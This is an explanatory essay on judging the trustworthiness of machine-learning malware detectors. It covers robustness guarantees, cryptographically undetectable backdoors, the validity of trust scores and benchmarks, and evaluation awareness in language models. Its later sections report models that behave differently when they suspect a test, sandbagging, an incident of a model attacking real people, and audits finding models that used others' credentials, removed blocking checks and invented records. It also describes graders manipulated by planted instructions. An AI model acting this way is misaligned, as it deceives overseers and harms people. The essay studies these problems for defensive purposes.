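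The toy detector lacks this property because adding a signature lowers its score by 10. If its designer dropped the signature term, additions could never help an attacker. But unpacking the file that scored 90 would still lower its score to 30, since unpacking removes a feature. Herzog and colleagues also exclude removal and obfuscation from their threat model. No attack in their benchmark got past MalSets, but the guarantee already implied that result because the attacks only added content. It is more informative that MalSets also performed as well as the best detectors when there was no attack. An earlier detector with the same kind of guarantee had lost about 13% of its detection rate.

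### Detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them

If a model can't classify disguised files correctly, it might still detect that they are disguised and pass them to an analyst. Researchers long assumed that detection was easier than correct classification. Carlini and Wagner cast doubt on this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) by bypassing ten detection methods, and Tramèr later proved a limit on how much easier detection can be.

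His theorem concerns a model that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose that, for a certain share of inputs, the model classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects an input and whose robust accuracy at distance ε/2 is at least that share. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect ten errors can correct five. The converse of the theorem also holds, so robust classification with rejection and without it are equivalent apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

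The theorem assumes a true distance, meaning one that is the same in both directions and that a detour can never shorten. This excludes patches stuck onto a picture, at least as researchers usually measure them. It also excludes an attacker who can only add content, because returning to the original file would require removing some. The classifier that the theorem guarantees may also take far too long to run. Vassilev and colleagues leave out these limitations when they describe detection as equivalent to robust classification.

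Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims are plausible. One published method claimed 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9 when allowed to reject pictures. That implies a classifier that reaches 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45 without rejecting any, where the best classifier known reached 30%. Of 14 such methods, 12 implied a breakthrough in robust classification that their designers had not mentioned. The claims could still be true, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier. But the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, and stronger attacks later defeated several of the methods.

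### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a perfect search for adversarial examples near ordinary files would take impractically long to find some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a malicious company that trains a model for a customer. They prove two results, which differ in what the customer can see.

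The first applies to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can deliver a model with a backdoor, and someone who can only query it cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. A customer's accuracy tests will therefore look normal however many files they include. But anyone with the secret key can slightly alter any input to get the verdict they want.

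In the second result, the customer can inspect everything, including the model's parameters and the training data. Even then, for certain simple training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one trained honestly. This assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems used in cryptography are hard to solve. The proof doesn't cover the methods behind most large modern networks. "Undetectable" here means only that a test would take too long. Vassilev and colleagues describe the backdoors as undetectable in a stronger sense, that there is no evidence to find.

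These results also limit certificates. If a training method always produces perfectly robust models, but no efficient test can distinguish them from backdoored copies in which every input has an adversarial example, then no efficient procedure can certify the robust models and never the copies. Such a procedure would itself be a distinguishing test. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies a modified model instead of the original. Goldwasser and colleagues show that added noise can neutralise a backdoor, provided the defender knows how large the triggering change can be.

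The attacker in these theorems controls the training. An attacker who can only tamper with the training data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model learns the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule the same way. But the defender first has to obtain files that contain the trigger, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who craft the training files themselves.

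A customer that worries more about its vendor than about outside attackers could ask for evidence about the training instead of the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that the vendor ran an agreed training method correctly, using random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. Such proofs currently take much more work than the training itself. They also suit a vendor that only rents out computing power better than one that sells its expertise, because a customer that could specify the whole training method would have little need for that expertise.

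## Measuring trustworthiness as a whole

A buyer who knows how often a detector withstands attack and how faithful its explanations are may still want a single answer about whether to rely on it. Researchers and companies offer trust ratings, benchmarks and overall scores for this purpose. Before using one to compare detectors, the buyer needs some reason to believe that it measures trustworthiness.

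*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a method from the social sciences for checking whether a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which it does. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from observable things such as income, but an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than income alone suggests.

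A poor proxy can do harm even if it is measured accurately. Some US healthcare programmes chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have exposed the problem.

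### Checking a trust score

Suppose a testing firm publishes a trust score for malware detectors that averages three numbers, each out of 100: accuracy on ordinary files, accuracy on files altered by one published attack, and users' ratings of the explanations. Jacobs and Wallach's checks could be applied to this score, starting with reliability and then covering seven aspects of validity.

*Test-retest reliability* means that repeated measurements agree if the thing measured hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The trust score could vary in the same way if each panel of users rated explanations differently.

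A stronger attack could also lower the score of an unchanged detector. If a trustworthy detector is one that won't fail, the old score was too high. If it is one with good evidence behind it, the old score may have been correct until the new attack appeared. The firm has to choose a definition before it can decide whether the drop is a fault in the measurement.

A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. A program that never raises an alarm would be 99.9% accurate in the organisation described earlier, where only 100 of 100,000 daily files are malicious. Anyone who noticed this would question the first number in the average.

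A measurement has *content validity* if it covers the whole concept. Because people disagree about what trustworthiness is, the firm has to state which meaning it chose. The score should then include everything relevant to that meaning and nothing else. This one omits backdoors and the vendor's conduct, and it includes ratings that a persuasive but false explanation can raise. The calculation should also match the structure of the concept, but averaging lets good explanations make up for missed malware, as in the earlier choice between two detectors.

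A score has *convergent validity* if it agrees with established measures of the same thing. No established measure of trustworthiness exists, and agreement with a poor measure can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach note that a tool for predicting reoffending that treats arrests as crimes would probably agree with other tools that do the same. Similarly, two trust scores based on the same weak attack would agree.

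*Discriminant validity* fails if the score mostly measures something other than trustworthiness. For example, if detectors with longer written explanations always scored higher, the firm might be measuring the length of the explanations.

*Predictive validity* is the extent to which the score predicts something relevant that the firm did not build into it, such as how many infections customers suffer next year. This is harder to check because attackers choose their targets. A good detector with millions of customers may face more skilled attacks than a bad one that few people use.

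A score has *hypothesis validity* if it fits what people already have reason to believe. A backdoor makes a detector less trustworthy, so the firm could plant one, repeat its tests and see whether the score falls. The score would probably stay the same, because the test files would not contain the trigger. This check takes little effort and would reveal a serious gap in most scores of this kind.

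*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the score. When US school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test results, teachers had an incentive to "teach to the test". Similarly, vendors would train their detectors against the one published attack, and malware authors would know to use another.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so despite these failures, the score still contains information about ordinary files, one attack and users' opinions. But a buyer would be better off seeing the three numbers separately, each labeled with what it measures.

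### What 43 papers measured

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI ethics. They found 235 articles that used the word "trustworthiness" and selected 43 that contributed to understanding it. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Security, robustness and resilience appeared in only four each, and reliability in three.

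The sample partly explains these numbers. FAccT stands for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, and researchers who study attacks usually publish elsewhere. The review suggests that people who study trustworthiness under that name seldom consider an attacker, but it doesn't show that AI research as a whole neglects security. Mehrotra and colleagues present the dimensions they counted as coming from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, although that vocabulary doesn't list explainability.

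They also looked for verification (confirming with objective evidence that a system has the specified properties) and validation (confirming this under real conditions of use). They found no explicit approach to either in 34 of the 43 papers. Five of the other nine used surveys, which can show what people think of a detector but cannot confirm that it resists attack.

In their review, Mehrotra and colleagues argue that the field confuses trust, which is a state of the user, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Some of the papers they reviewed used ratings from users or records of whether users followed the system's advice. Others used technical measures such as precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct. The reviewers found little theory connecting the two kinds of measurement.

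Confusing trust with trustworthiness matters most when someone wants to exploit the confusion. A vendor can raise users' trust by redesigning the screen without changing the detector, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that makes the detector less trustworthy without changing how much anyone trusts it. A questionnaire that measures users' trust would therefore detect the effect of the redesign but not the backdoor.

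### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Recording what people do with AI advice is better than asking how they feel about it, but some behavioural measures also don't show whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Two such measures are how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched their decision after seeing its advice, each reported in eight of the experiments.

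Schemmer and colleagues introduced two newer measures in 2023, which require people to decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

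These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical experiment shows. Analysts first classify 100 files on their own. A detector is right about 80 of the files, and the analysts are right about 60 of those 80 and 14 of the other 20. Half the analysts then see only the detector's verdict. The rest also see an explanation from a program that picks the features that best fit the verdict, whether or not the detector used them.

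| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Final decisions that agree with the detector | 80 | 94 |
| Decisions switched after the advice | 14 | 28 |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 78 |

The explanation raises trust, agreement and switching, but reduces correct decisions from 84 to 78, because analysts accept four more correct verdicts and ten more wrong ones. A vendor who reported only the first four rows could present the explanation as a success.

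The result also depends on how often the detector is wrong. With the explanation, analysts are correct on 95% of files with a right verdict, up from 90%, but on only 10% of files with a wrong verdict, down from 60%. If the detector were wrong on 5% of files, the explanation would raise correct decisions from 88.5% to about 91%. It does harm once the detector is wrong on more than one file in 11. If attackers raised the share of wrong verdicts to 40%, analysts would be correct on 61% of files with the explanation, compared with 78% without it. An explanation that helps in an experiment using the detector's everyday error rate can therefore do harm under attack.

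Schemmer and colleagues' measures also leave out every case in which the analyst and the AI agree from the start, even when both are wrong. A malware author would most like to cause this kind of mistake, with a file that looks harmless to both the detector and the analyst. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that counts these cases, but only two of the 22 experiments used it.

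The real experiments give mixed results. Some found that explanations caused people to rely on wrong advice, while others found no effect from explanations based on examples or features. Requiring people to think before they accepted advice tended to help. Twenty of the 22 experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, who differ from security analysts, and seven used simulated AI. These measures all depend on both the detector and the people using it, so a buyer would need to repeat them with its own analysts.

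### Benchmarks that combine many tests

Other researchers test the system for several properties at once, without involving users. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark for language models by Sun, Huang and colleagues, proposes eight dimensions of trustworthiness. It tests six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The two it doesn't test are transparency and accountability. Sun and colleagues ran 16 models on more than 30 datasets and found that models that did well on trustworthiness also tended to be more useful.

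That finding raises a question of discriminant validity. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They combined each model's results on several capability tests into one score, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it across models. Many tracked it closely, including a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, and more capable models did worse on a benchmark that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a hazard.

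A trustworthiness benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate closely with capability, since knowing more facts probably does make a model more truthful. But if ten models rank in the same order on both, the trustworthiness ranking doesn't help a buyer choose between them. A developer could also raise its trustworthiness score just by training a larger model, and call this progress on safety.

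Combining benchmark scores can hide such patterns. Suppose a more capable model gains ten points on truthfulness and loses ten on hazardous knowledge, where knowing more lowers the score. Its average stays the same, although it has become more useful both to honest users and to people who want to build weapons.

An average can also hide the weakness an attacker would exploit, such as a low score on privacy. Even that score may overstate privacy if it comes from a fixed list of prompts, a weakness of testing that Nasr and colleagues exposed with adaptive attacks.

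TrustGen, a 2025 successor by Huang, Gao and colleagues, produces new test cases and varies their wording. It covers language models, image generators and models that interpret pictures. New cases make it harder for a developer to train on the test, but they don't make the test adaptive. A benchmark with an attacker model would have to state the attacker's budget and report the success rate of the best attack found within that budget.

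Many benchmarks also use one language model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice. The grader is a measuring instrument, so testers need to know whether it gives the same answer the same grade twice, and whether irrelevant features, such as length, raise the grade. In a security test, they also need to know whether an answer can manipulate the grader. If an answer contains instructions addressed to the grader, a high score may reflect a successful attack.

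### Trustworthiness as a web ranking

In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues tried to make overall assessments less subjective by adapting two methods for ranking web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. TrustRank starts with pages that people have selected as trusted and passes trust along their links. Papademas and colleagues drew similar networks for imaginary AI systems, linking requirements from the European guidelines to the components they depend on.

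In one network, the item "resilience to attack and security" received a TrustRank score of 0.0987 when the researchers put it and three other items on the trusted list. When they listed only accuracy and reliability, with everything else unchanged, its score fell to zero. No other item in the network passes trust to this one, so its score depends entirely on whether it is on the trusted list.

People therefore make subjective judgements about the list and the links instead of the score. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that people choose the trusted items, and that their study lacked detailed data on real systems. Their method might still help an engineer see how many requirements depend on one component. But it does not include attacks, so a detector would have the same network and score with or without a backdoor. A vendor that drew its own network could also choose the links that gave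 the best score.

### When a model recognises the test

All tests of behaviour assume that a system behaves in use much as it does under test, but language models can now often tell testing from use. 凤凰网's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) describes findings that AISI published on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 reportedly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

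A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and may behave normally even if it does. Still, the finding makes test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 test runs. If the runs were independent and representative of real use, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of cases. But if only the 40 runs in which it didn't consider whether it was being tested were representative, the same confidence level would allow for misbehaviour in up to about 7% of cases. Even those 40 runs may not be representative, since a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

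The size of the problem depends on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

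An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice describes the results as very tentative. If they hold more widely, an obvious test could underestimate the newer model's cheating almost fivefold.

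Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests with the same models in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. On a test of whether agents respect warnings, the gaps were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

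The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen then told a model that it was under evaluation, its results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong objective moved them substantially in opposite directions. The size of the gap is less certain than this effect, because the tests were only approximately matched to real cases.

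Testers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that models always behave worse in real use. They have to measure the effect for each model and test. They can vary what a model believes about the test while keeping the task the same, and compare test results with records of real use. More realistic tests help, but later models may still recognise them as tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that newer models detect inconsistencies that earlier ones missed, even in simulations built from real conversations.

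Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers to treat a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

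Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a model may fail a test because it misunderstood what the test required. For security, this only partly excuses the failure, because if a model is less careful when it believes nothing is real, an attacker can try to make it believe that. For example, a malware author could write in a flagged file that the whole task is a simulation, and an agent that believed this might release the file.

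A model may also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming in an assessment, which is called "sandbagging". Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses this behavior. The risk report also warns that models may understand more about how people monitor them than researchers think, which would make monitoring a weaker check on test results.

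### An argument instead of a score

An assurance argument starts with a specific claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An organisation could claim, for example, that attackers who can submit 1,000 files, but have no copy of its detector, will get less than 5% of their malware to employees. With the detector, sandbox and gate described earlier, the argument might need three supporting claims:

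| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No file reaches an employee without passing the gate | Inspection of permissions and network settings | An administrator's account that can bypass the gate |
| The detector and sandbox seldom miss the same malicious file | Adaptive attacks on both at once | A stronger attack, or retraining without new tests |
| Nobody has planted a backdoor in the detector | Records of the training data and process | An untraced data source, or a dishonest vendor |

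A buyer can see if the third claim has no evidence, whereas an average would hide this. The argument also includes a description of the attacker and a list of events that should lead someone to reopen it.

The argument holds only if every claim is true, which limits how much confidence it can give. If the organisation is 95% confident in each of the three claims, its confidence in all of them together could be as low as 85%, because the three 5% chances of error might not overlap. A separate argument can increase confidence, provided that the same fault doesn't undermine both.

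Companies that develop language models already collect several kinds of evidence about them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and invented records. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also intends to maintain parallel lines of argument. But these lines are not fully independent, because a model that recognises both tests and monitoring could weaken both at once.

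An assurance argument, like an explanation of a verdict, can also be persuasive but unsound because it omits something important. The vendor usually writes the argument, chooses the evidence and decides which objections to mention. Someone without the vendor's incentives therefore needs the access to check it.

### Who may look, and what they may publish

In late 2026, two developers agreed to give outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

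In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

This access may give evaluators inside a company evidence that no outside test provides, such as how tests compare with real use or whether the company reported an unfavourable result. The agreed scope of access matters because evaluators might examine a model's behaviour thoroughly without seeing the records that would reveal a poisoned dataset. Their reports would then support only some of the claims in an assurance argument.

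There is a legitimate security reason to redact the details of an unfixed weakness, since publishing them would help attackers, but redaction could also hide the weakness from buyers. An evaluator could reduce this conflict by stating which claim a redacted passage concerns, and whether it supports or undermines that claim, without revealing how an attack works. Delaying publication by a few weeks may give engineers time to fix a fault, but customers who keep using the system in the meantime are exposed to anyone who discovers the fault independently.

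The arrangements are also voluntary, and each company agreed terms with its own evaluators. By contrast, bank examiners answer to a regulator, which a bank cannot replace if it dislikes their findings. A buyer reading one of these reports therefore needs to know who could end the evaluator's access, as well as what the evaluator saw and in which version of the system.
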